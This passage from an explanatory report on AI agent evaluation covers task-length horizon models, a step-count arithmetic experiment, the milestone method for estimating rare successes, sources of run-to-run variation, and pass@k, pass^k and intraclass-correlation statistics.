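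Later results fit the half-life model less well. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. With a constant hazard, its 80% horizon would be nearly 4 hours, but METR estimated about 1 hour 10 minutes.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

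S(t) = e^−(t / λ)^k

The parameter λ sets the time scale, and the shape parameter k sets how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Here is how much k matters for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

| | k = 1 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---:|---:|
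| 80% horizon | 3 h 13 min | 1 h 31 min |
| 99% horizon | 9 min | 31 seconds |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% |

The lower Weibull shape parameter predicts higher success rates on very long tasks but a much shorter 99% horizon. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, which seems right, because the available data are not enough to distinguish between the two curves.

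### What a horizon curve leaves open

The falling hazard in these fits resembles the one in the mixed test above and could have the same cause. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that if the slope β of METR's logistic curve is at most 1, a collection of tasks that each have a constant hazard can produce exactly that curve, given the right spread of difficulty. A collection in which every task has a rising hazard can also produce it.

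More generally, suppose that every task has a Weibull hazard with the same shape k, multiplied by a factor that depends on the task's difficulty. Any k of at least β can then produce the curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, β is about 0.6, so the hazard within a task might fall, stay constant or rise. Testing more tasks would make the curve more precise but would not narrow this range. Zhao simulated tasks that all had constant hazards, fitted a Weibull curve to the pooled results and got a shape of 0.53, which is lower than the value from which Ord inferred that hazards fall.

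Testers can estimate k by running each task more than once. If one run succeeds with probability e^−H, where H is the hazard added up over the whole task, then two independent runs both succeed with probability e^−2H. A single run of a task with twice the total hazard has the same chance of success. If the hazard is constant, that task is twice as long. In general it is 2^(1/k) times as long, which is 1.4 times for k = 2 and 3.2 times for k = 0.6. A tester can plot how often one run succeeds and how often two runs both succeed against task length, and estimate k from the horizontal distance between the curves. The more often two runs of a task agree, the closer the curves are and the higher the estimate of k.

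This method needs several assumptions:

- two runs of the same task are independent, apart from sharing the task's difficulty
- the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks
- the single-run curve has METR's logistic shape
- the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task

Zhao's main analyses of two releases of METR's data found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For some of the strongest models, the estimates suggested a rising hazard. When Zhao compared only runs started at different times, the whole confidence interval for k was above 1 for all five leading models in the older release and for three of five in the newer one. But when Zhao used only the tasks in the newer release whose human times METR had measured, the interval was not entirely above 1 for any of the ten leading models. So even if the assumptions hold, the case for a rising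 hazard is far from settled.

### The same 24 steps in a longer task

The last assumption in the list is the hardest to check, because METR's data contain each task at only one length. Results recorded only at the end of a task usually can't show that the assumption is false. If early steps are harder in longer tasks, success falls faster with length, as it would if the hazard rose within every task.

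Zhao therefore built a task that comes in two lengths. A language model gets a starting number x₀ and two lists, a and b, and has to calculate

xₖ = aₖ × xₖ₋₁ + bₖ

for each k in turn. If x₀ is 2, a₁ is 3 and b₁ is 1, then x₁ is 7. Every value is a single digit, so each step is easy, and a program can check them all. The short version asks for 24 values. The long version asks for 48, and its first 24 steps are identical to those of the short one. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such problems eight times at each length, with reasoning switched on.

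The agent got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 (72%) when the task had 48 steps. It did better on the short version for 65 problems, better on the long version for 17, and equally well on both for the other 18. Each problem was tested at both lengths, so differences in difficulty between problems can't explain the gap.

The pⁿ formula fails badly here. If all 24 steps of a task succeed 87% of the time, the formula gives a success rate of about 76% for 48 steps. But in the long version, even the first 24 steps succeeded less often than that, and the second 24 were much less reliable. The chance of getting all 48 right was about 50 percentage points lower than it would have been if the second half had been as reliable as the first.

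Three further experiments, each with new problems, confirmed that accuracy on the shared steps was lower in the longer task. In one of them, the drop occurred in steps 19 to 24, where the failure rate was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

Another experiment separated the effect of list length from that of the number of values requested by giving the model lists of 48 numbers but telling it to stop at 24. Doubling the lists lowered accuracy on the first 24 steps by 11.5 points, although it added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for twice as many values lowered accuracy by another 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. The instruction to stop seemed to raise accuracy by 3.3 points, which leaves a total drop of 9.5 points.

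A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop of 31.5 points on the first 48 steps of a 96-step task. The longer lists accounted for about half of it, and asking for more values probably contributed too. In 69 of the 800 long runs, this model gave no answer the grading program could read. Counting all 69 as correct would still leave a drop of at least 22.8 points.

When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value of x₂₄ and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the model's error rate returned to the level of a short task. Splitting a long task into parts may therefore help, provided something checks the result of each part before the next begins.

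The experiments used two fairly small open models and one kind of arithmetic, without tools, so they don't show that the same thing happens in METR's tasks. It plausibly does, because a job that takes a person longer often comes with more files and instructions to read at the start. A tester can find out by giving agents some tasks at two lengths and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. Until then, it is safer to measure success at the length that matters than to calculate it from shorter tasks.

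### Multiplying stages to estimate rare successes

Measuring at full length isn't practical when full success is very rare. If an agent completes a dangerous task once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who runs it 400 times has a 96% chance of seeing no success at all. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the milestone method for such cases. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, give a simplified version of it. The tester divides the task into stages, each ending at a milestone, and runs the agent many times on each stage, starting from a state in which someone has already completed the earlier ones. The estimate for the whole task is the product

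P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of reaching the second milestone from the first. If an agent passes each of four stages 10% of the time, 100 runs per stage would give about ten successes at each, and the product would be close to 1 in 10,000. The typical error would be around 60% of that figure, which is crude but far more informative than 400 failures.

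Multiplying the stages' success rates requires fewer assumptions than pⁿ, since the stages can have different success rates and the agent can repair mistakes within a stage. Højmark and colleagues proved that this product varies less than a direct estimate with the same number of runs per stage, as long as every successful run must pass through the milestones in order.

They then compared the method with direct measurement on ten strongly sequential tasks, using 100 full runs and 100 runs per milestone. When a full run counted as a success only if the agent also submitted every intermediate answer in the right order, the true rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on one task. When only the final answer had to be right, it fell outside on seven, and the method consistently underestimated it because agents had found routes that skipped or reordered the milestones. Sequential tasks should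 have suited the method, so the problem is probably worse for open-ended work such as debugging a large program. In a test of dangerous abilities, underestimating the success rate is a worse mistake than overestimating it.

The estimate can also be too high, because an agent that starts from a prepared state doesn't have to deal with its own earlier errors or accumulated text. On Zhao's arithmetic task, multiplying the success rates of two separate 24-step halves would greatly overstate the chance of completing all 48 steps.

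The method can set a very low limit on the success rate even when the agent never succeeds. Phuong and colleagues tested two early Gemini models on a task with four milestones, and each model failed all ten runs at every milestone. From each model's 40 failures, they calculated that its chance of completing the whole task in one attempt was below 1 in 2,700, with 97.5% probability. Forty failed runs of the complete task could only have put the limit at about 9%. The lower limit comes entirely from multiplying four small probabilities, so it depends on the assumptions that the milestones are the only route and that the prepared states are realistic.

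A real agent might also try more than once. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked how many attempts an agent could make, given the same 40 failures, with its chance of eventual success still below 1%. They count each try at a single milestone as one attempt. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, and 10 if the agent keeps each milestone it has passed.

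The gap is so large because an agent that keeps its progress doesn't need consecutive successes. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing each of four milestones and makes 20 attempts in total. Its chance of completing the task is about 1 in 6 million if failures erase its progress, and about 1 in 23,000 if they don't.

Both calculations assume that the agent's chance at a milestone never exceeds the rate measured in the test, whatever happened in earlier attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test doesn't check this. The assumption could fail if the agent learns from its failures, or if several milestones depend on one hidden factor, such as whether the agent knows how to use a particular tool. If that factor alone decides success at two milestones and is present 10% of the time, the agent passes both 10% of the time, but multiplying the two rates gives 1%.

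## Why two runs of the same agent differ

Giving an agent a 95% chance of completing a step assumes that it can pass the step in one run and fail it in the next. The invented agent had a case average of 81.25% in its first run and 65% in its second. This difference can't come from the random weights that language models have before training, though that is a common explanation, because both runs used the same trained model.

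### When random initialisation matters

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine the probabilities it computes for the next token. Software sets them to random values before training (random initialisation), and training then adjusts them little by little. The developer saves the final values to a file. Every later run loads that file, so the weights are the same each time.

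Random initialisation adds noise only when someone retrains the model between measurements, so it doesn't affect a company's tests of a finished model. It matters to a researcher who wants to know whether new training data produce a better agent, because two models trained on the same data from different starting weights will get somewhat different scores.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further for a particular purpose, falls in between. It starts from saved weights, but a popular method called LoRA keeps those weights fixed and trains small added sets of weights, some of which start at random values. The order of the training examples is usually random as well.

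Software gets its random numbers from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. A training seed fixes the starting weights and often the order of the data. A sampling seed fixes the choice of tokens when a finished model generates text. Papers often report results "over three seeds", which can mean three runs of one model with different sampling seeds or three different models trained with different training seeds. The runs with different sampling seeds show how much one model's results vary.

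### The random choice of tokens

Once a model is trained, the most obvious source of variation between runs is the random sampling of each token. If the airline's agent has a 70% chance of searching by date and a 30% chance of searching by price, some runs will start with a date search and others with a price search. Each later response depends on the text so far, so an early difference can affect the rest of the run.

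Run-to-run variation is larger in longer interactions. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) tested five open models on function-calling tasks with ten seeds each. Scores were fairly stable on tasks with one conversational turn but deviated by up to about 3% on tasks with several.

Temperature 0 removes the random draw of each token, while a fixed sampling seed keeps the draw but reuses the same random numbers in each run. Either method gives identical text in two runs only if the model computes the same probabilities both times, and on an ordinary server it often doesn't.

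### Rounding that depends on other users

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4.

(1230 + 4) + 4 = 1230 + 4 = 1230

1230 + (4 + 4) = 1230 + 8 = 1240

In the first line, rounding removes each 4 separately. In the second, the two 4s are added together first, and their sum of 8 is large enough to change the rounded total. The exact answer is 1238. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, added one set of eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

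Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, showed that the order of additions varies mainly because of changes in batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. The software divides up the additions according to batch size, so a request can get slightly different results when the server is busier. Many people had assumed that the order varied because a chip's many processors finish their parts of a sum at unpredictable times, but repeating the same multiplication on the same data on such a chip gives exactly the same result every time.

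To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen3 model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the lab replaced the arithmetic routines with ones that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were the same.

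Rounding usually changes a probability too little to affect the choice of token. At temperature 0, it matters only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied. With a fixed seed, it matters when the random number falls close to the boundary between two tokens. Suppose the model gives "hold" a probability of 60.00% and "search" 40.00%, so the software picks "hold" for any random number below 0.6000 and "search" otherwise. If the random number is 0.60004, the software picks "search", but if rounding raises the probability of "hold" to 60.01%, it picks "hold" for the same random number.

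Such near-ties are rare, but one is enough to make two runs diverge. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated 512-token answers to 350 requests, first one at a time and then on a busy server. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common. Bjarnason and colleagues traced two runs of an agent at temperature 0. The runs first differed at token 94, in the wording of the model's reasoning, and the agent repaired the software in only one of them.

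Scores change less than the text does, because different wording often leads to the same answer. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems (2.5%). The score would change by less than that if some answers became right while others became wrong. An agent has more chances to diverge than a model answering one question, because it may make hundreds of model calls in a run.

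Other things besides batch size also vary inside a server. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the server may process a long prompt in several pieces, and may keep its earlier calculations in a cache or discard and redo them. Splitting the prompt or redoing calculations can change the order of the additions. An agent sends mostly the same text with every call, so it relies heavily on this cache.

### The cost of identical outputs

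Forcing a server to add numbers in the same order every time makes it slower. In a test with 1,000 short answers, the standard software took 26 seconds, Thinking Machines Lab's first fixed-order version took 55, and an improved version took 42. Gond and colleagues measured a server producing 931 tokens a second for 11 simultaneous requests. When one of those requests needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the speed fell to about 415 tokens a second.

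Their own system generates text at full speed and then recomputes the recent tokens in a batch of fixed size. If a token differs from the recomputed one, the system discards everything from that point and continues from the last match. More than half of the requests needed no correction. *CoRun* (2026) fills up batches with padding so that their size doesn't change. This works because most routines give a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same.

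By November 2026, making output repeatable added little time. Xin and colleagues kept most of the fast routines and fixed only the few settings that the server would otherwise choose according to the batch. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the repeatable modes already built into two popular serving programs. Repeatability is guaranteed only within one installation, so different chips or a new software version can still change the output.

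Identical outputs help with finding bugs, but they can make an agent look more reliable than it is. If the model, tools and starting state are all perfectly repeatable, the agent will either pass a case every time or fail it every time, so ten runs provide no more information than one. They don't show how often the agent would succeed on an ordinary server or with a slightly different wording of the customer's request.

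### Hosted models that change

A tester who uses a model over the internet can't inspect its weights or the server it runs on. The provider may put newer weights under the same model name, or keep the weights and change the serving software or default settings. The hosting service alone can make a large difference to whether a model finishes a long task, as Pai and Xian's MD5 runs showed.

Setting a sampling seed does not protect against such changes, and it may not even make two consecutive requests agree. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports that outputs still varied when the researchers sent a fixed seed to their provider. They also logged the identity of the model and of the system that served it, to help them investigate odd results later.

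More runs average out the effect of random token sampling, but not the effect of a change to the model. If a tester measures one agent in March and another in June, the second may score higher because of an update that would have helped both. Alternating runs of the two agents over the same few days makes this much less likely.

### Tools, websites and simulated users

Testers can restore a database to its starting state before each run, but they can't do this to a live website. Prices change, pages disappear and search engines return different results. A difference as small as the current time in a tool's output changes the model's context, so its response may differ even if the server is perfectly repeatable and the temperature is 0.

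Test cases can also stop working as the software they depend on changes. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026), released in May 2026, changed 28 tasks. Pass rates rose most on tasks that agents had been failing because of software changes, unsuitable memory or time limits, or faulty instructions. After the update, every task had at least one successful run, including several that no agent had solved before.

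Simulated users are another source of randomness. The customer in τ-bench is a language model, so it may give its reservation number at once in one run and only when asked in another. Fixing the agent's sampling seed doesn't remove this variation. Fixing the customer's seed as well helps only until the agent sends a different message, because the customer is then replying to different text.

### Memory limits and time-outs

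Coding agents install programs and run tests, so their results depend on the computer they work on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) measured this effect by running the same Claude model in the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different limits on memory and processing power. The table shows three of these limits.

| Limit on each task | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest limit |
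|---|---:|---|
| The recommended amount, with no leeway | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Tripling the memory limit prevented many crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limit prevented few further crashes, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points because the agent used the extra memory to solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of standard tools. Under a tight limit, the computer runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves and don't need the tools.

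The 6-point difference is between two set-ups, so more runs in either one would not reveal it or average it out. A strict limit also adds noise within a single set-up, since a brief jump in memory use may end one run and not the next. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, Anthropic found a gap of only 1.54 points between the normal amount of memory and five times as much, using 227 problems with ten runs each.

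When a test has a time limit, a busy search service can lower an agent's score. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) stopped any attempt at a question that reached 120 seconds and marked it incorrect. They argue that this reflects real use, which is reasonable for a customer who won't wait. Anthropic has noticed pass rates rising and falling with the time of day, probably because model servers are busier at some hours, though it has not measured the effect properly. It suggests running tests at several times and on several days, and being sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match.

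Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set its limits. In version 4.0, every task has a time limit of 8 hours, which leading models rarely or never reach, though Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on the whole test, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

Infrastructure trouble can also remove cases from a test. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini. If a model scored 70% on those 477, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would have solved.

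### The grader

The grader can give different scores even when the agent does exactly the same thing. Ma, Feng and colleagues regraded saved runs and showed that a model judge may give the same run different grades. Grading programs can also be inconsistent, for example if they test a website before it has finished starting up. Terminal-Bench 4.0 repaired 19 tasks, partly because of unreliable results like these. Setting the agent's temperature to 0 does not make the grader more consistent.

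Terminal-Bench now raises the first part of its version number when the tasks, tools or limits change, and testers then have to run their agents again. If only the grading changes, it raises the second part, and testers can regrade saved runs.

### Training the same model again

Random initialisation does matter when a model is retrained. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. The standard deviation of the models' scores was 0.21 points on HellaSwag (10,042 questions), 1.11 on HumanEval (164 questions) and 2.15 on COPA (100 questions). The smaller tests had larger spreads because each question counts for more. The models were weak by today's standards, and they answered separate questions rather than working as agents.

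Few researchers can afford to train ten models from scratch, so more recent studies repeat only the last stage of training. In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for machine-learning work three times. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely. All three versions started from the same weights, and the seed changed only the order of the tasks and the model's random choices during training. The three agents succeeded in 69.2%, 68.0% and 68.8% of runs, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points.

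Each of those percentages comes from 250 runs, ten on each of 25 tasks. Even if the three agents were equally good, chance could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.9 points between their scores, so the training seed may have made no difference. Three results are too few to rule out a larger effect, but they are enough to support the paper's main comparison, because the same agent trained with a simpler reward averaged 47.9%, about 21 points lower.

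*DAGent* (Liu, Sun and Tan, 2026) trained web-research agents with seeds that changed both the data order and LoRA's starting weights. The standard deviation was below 1.6 points on all three tests. Model size may also matter. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained code-writing models from three seeds, and the standard deviation was below 0.5 points for models with 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion.

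*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) had Claude Code and Codex improve a small language model. Most standard deviations in the trained models' scores over three training seeds were between 1 and 3 points, but they reached 5.6 points on maths for the models trained by Claude Code and 6.9 on code for those trained by Codex.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) shows how much the training seed alone can change a score. The researchers had spent weeks comparing training recipes for models that reason in Greek before they repeated one recipe with different seeds. The three scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest was larger than any effect of data or recipe that they had measured. They estimated that they would have needed about 11 training runs per recipe to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm one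 of 3.2 points.

Much of the drop came from logic questions, where the weak model's score fell from above 50% to 35.6%. The model also left out the requested answer line in 41% of its responses, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute the whole gap to training because they tested at temperature 0. Rounding on the server could have contributed, but probably not much, because a change in load affected only 2.5% of answers in Xin and colleagues' test.

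### Which sources vary in which kind of repeat

A tester can repeat an experiment at three levels. Repeating the sampling means sending a saved context to the same model and collecting a new response, without running any tool calls. Repeating the run means starting the whole test case again. Repeating the training means training a new model and having it attempt the case. The last column shows whether setting the agent's temperature to 0 or fixing its sampling seed removes each source of variation.

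| Source of variation | Repeat the sampling | Repeat the run | Repeat the training and the run | Removed by temperature 0 or a fixed sampling seed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Varies | Varies | Varies | Yes |
| Rounding that depends on the server's load | Varies | Varies | Varies | No |
| Changes to a hosted model or its server | May vary | May vary | May vary | No |
| Tools, websites and simulated users | Fixed | May vary | May vary | No |
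| Memory limits and time-outs while tools run | Fixed | May vary | May vary | No |
| Grader | Not used | May vary | May vary | No |
| Starting weights and order of training data | Fixed | Fixed | Varies, unless the training seed is fixed | No |

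## How much completion scores vary from run to run

Token sampling, server load, simulated users and graders all affect whether an agent passes a case in a particular run. Their combined effect on the score depends mostly on how many cases the agent can pass in one run and fail in another.

### The spread on a fixed set of cases

Suppose an agent passes case i with probability pᵢ. Its result in one run is 1 or 0, and the variance of that result (the average squared distance from its mean) is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and 0 when the agent always passes or always fails. If the results of different cases are independent, their variances add up. The full success rate is the number of passes divided by N, so its standard deviation over repeated runs of the test is

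√(p₁(1 − p₁) + … + p_N(1 − p_N)) / N

If an agent always passes 250 of a test's 500 cases and has an independent 50% chance of passing each of the others, its average score is 75%. Each of the uncertain cases has a variance of 0.25, so the total variance is 250 × 0.25, or 62.5. The standard deviation is the square root of that, which is 7.9 cases or 1.6 percentage points, and the best and worst of ten runs would typically be about 5 points apart.

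Another agent could average 75% with no variation between runs by always passing the same 375 cases and failing the rest. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each case would have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, the largest possible at that average. The common shortcut √(S(1 − S) / N), which uses only the score S and the number of cases N, assumes this worst case.

A tester has to estimate each pᵢ from a few runs. Because the observed success rate is calculated from those same runs, p(1 − p) comes out too small on average, and multiplying it by m / (m − 1) for m runs corrects this. The invented agent passed cases B and C in two of three runs, so the corrected value for each is 2/9 × 3/2, or 1/3. Cases A and D add nothing because their results were the same in every run. The standard deviation of the full success rate is therefore √(2/3) / 4, or about 20 points, so the drop from 75% in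 run 1 to 50% in run 2 is within normal run-to-run variation.

### Sixty thousand runs of the same 500 repairs

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this spread on SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two scaffolds, tested each pair at its usual temperature and at 0, and ran every set-up ten times on all 500 cases, making 60,000 attempts in total. The table shows the average success rate and the standard deviation between runs.

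| Model | Scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

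The standard deviations are close to the 1.6 points of the worked example, and the gaps between the best and worst runs, 2.2 to 6.0 points, are about what ten draws with that spread should produce. The standard deviations are all below the 1.7 to 2.2 points that the shortcut formula predicts, because each agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails many of the cases.

Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread in any of the six pairs, and in four the spread was larger. A standard deviation calculated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so the increases may be due to chance. But these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that temperature 0 removes most of the noise. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other.

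Setting the temperature to 0 only delays when two runs diverge. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first differing token moved from position 5 to 56, and for Qwen3-32B from 9 to 32. Either way, the runs diverged within the first 1% of their tokens and had nearly the whole task left to diverge further.

In the pair of runs that split at token 94, the task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages of a Paginator object in Django, a popular web framework. One run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and searched a single file whose location it had guessed. The guess was right, but the agent inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the file. The other run continued with "Let me check the Django source code", searched a whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and made a correct repair. One pair can't prove that the wording decided the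 outcome, since the first run could have made the same mistake after a wider search.

### At least one success, or every time

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a case passes, averaged over the cases. Pass^k is the average chance that all k runs pass. For a case with success probability p, these chances are 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pᵏ. With k = 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate.

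If an agent passes a case in s of m runs, the usual estimates for that case are

pass@k = 1 − (m − s choose k) / (m choose k)

pass^k = (s choose k) / (m choose k)

where (a choose b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a, and is 0 if b is larger than a. The second formula is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run passed. The invented agent passed its four cases 3, 2, 2 and 0 times out of 3.

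| Case | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^2 | pass^3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 66.7% | 100% | 33.3% | 0% |
| C | 66.7% | 100% | 33.3% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 58.3% | 75% | 41.7% | 25% |

The gap between pass@3 and pass^3 is 50 points because two of the four cases had mixed results. *AM-Bench* (2026) measures inconsistency by this gap. It ran each of 20 combinations of model and scaffold three times per task and condition.

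Pass@1 and pass^2 also give the standard deviation of a full success rate. Their difference is the average of p − p², or p(1 − p), so the standard deviation is √((pass@1 − pass^2) / N). For the invented agent, that is √(0.167 / 4), or 20 points again.

The right measure depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. A programmer who can test each repair and discard the bad ones benefits from a high pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. An airline customer needs a high pass^5, the chance that all five succeed, because a failed attempt may already have charged the card. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%.

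Agents can solve a hard task once but rarely repeat the success. *ORAgentBench* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro three attempts at each of its operations research tasks. Of the 34 hard tasks, the agent solved 11 at least once but only one every time. Its average success rate of 13.7% implies that it solved nine of the 11 exactly once. On the coding tasks of *SWE Atlas* (2026), pass@3 scores, which require one success in three attempts, were two to three times as high as pass^3 scores, which require all three to succeed.

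A low pass^3 can hide improvement, since an agent that goes from one success to two in three runs still scores zero on that task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore also compares the number of successes on each task before and after a change.

Some papers define pass^k differently. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) uses it for the chance that an agent handles k different examples of one type of task, such as k different incident reports. That score also reflects differences in difficulty between the examples, so it isn't comparable with a pass^k from reruns of one case.

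### ThinkingBox: 65% on average, 25% every time

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* reports an average score of 65.36% for GPT-5.4 over 10,140 attempts, 20 at each of 507 business tasks, such as adding a request for a quiet room to a hotel booking. The model passed 91.12% of the tasks at least once, but only 25.25% in all 20 attempts.

The tasks must differ greatly in difficulty, with many that GPT-5.4 nearly always passes and others that it nearly always fails. If it had a 65.36% chance on every task, its chance of passing a given task 20 times in a row would be 0.6536²⁰, or about 1 in 5,000. It would then probably have passed none of the 507 tasks on all 20 runs, and would almost certainly have passed every task at least once. It actually passed 128 tasks (25.25%) on all 20 runs and never passed 45. If the tasks were equally difficult, the model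 would need a success rate of about 93% to pass 25.25% of them on all 20 runs.

The newer results of Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, cover 18 models and include two pairs with similar averages.

| Model | Average success | Tasks never passed | Tasks sometimes passed | Tasks always passed | Standard deviation of one run, points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 | 0.9 |
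| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 | 0.8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 | 1.6 |

A company that wants an agent to work unattended would prefer Claude Opus 5 to GPT-5.4, and GPT-6 Astra to Kimi-K3. If the company can check the results and safely retry, it could prefer GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3 instead, because they found a solution to many more tasks.

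The last column is calculated from the published standard errors. For pass-or-fail results, S(1 − S) equals the variance of p between cases plus the average of p(1 − p) within them. For GPT-5.4, S(1 − S) is 0.226, and the standard error implies that about 0.13 of this is variation between cases. The remaining 0.10 is variation within cases, which gives √(0.10 / 507), or 1.4 points. Some of this variation comes from the simulated customer, which also words its replies differently in each run.

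Counts of tasks passed in all 20 runs are a safer way to compare models than the paper's own pass^20 figures. For most models, those figures are averages of (s/20)²⁰, where s is the number of successful runs, which is too high on average. If the true chance of success on a task is 95%, the chance of 20 successes in a row is 36%, but (s/20)²⁰ averages 52% over many sets of 20 runs. Li, Ko and colleagues chose this formula because the unbiased one gives zero for any task with a single failure and so can't separate weak models. But the paper's figure for Claude Opus 5 is 47.53%, which is exactly the share of tasks it always passed (241 out of 507). For GPT-5.4 the paper gives 30.62%, while the share always passed is 25.25%.

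### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) turns the same split into one number:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the between-case variance and σ_w² is the within-case variance, the average of p(1 − p). The ICC is 1 when each case gives the same result on every run but some cases pass and others fail, and 0 when all cases have the same success rate.

Mustahsan and colleagues calculated the ICC for two sets of questions that agents answer using tools or documents. They used all 165 questions in the public part of GAIA, which has three levels of difficulty, and 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. Most agents attempted each question 64 times. The within-case variances below are calculated from the paper's other figures for GAIA.

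| GAIA level | Model with web search | Accuracy | ICC | Within-case variance |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.078 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.054 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.061 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.064 |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.044 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.094 |

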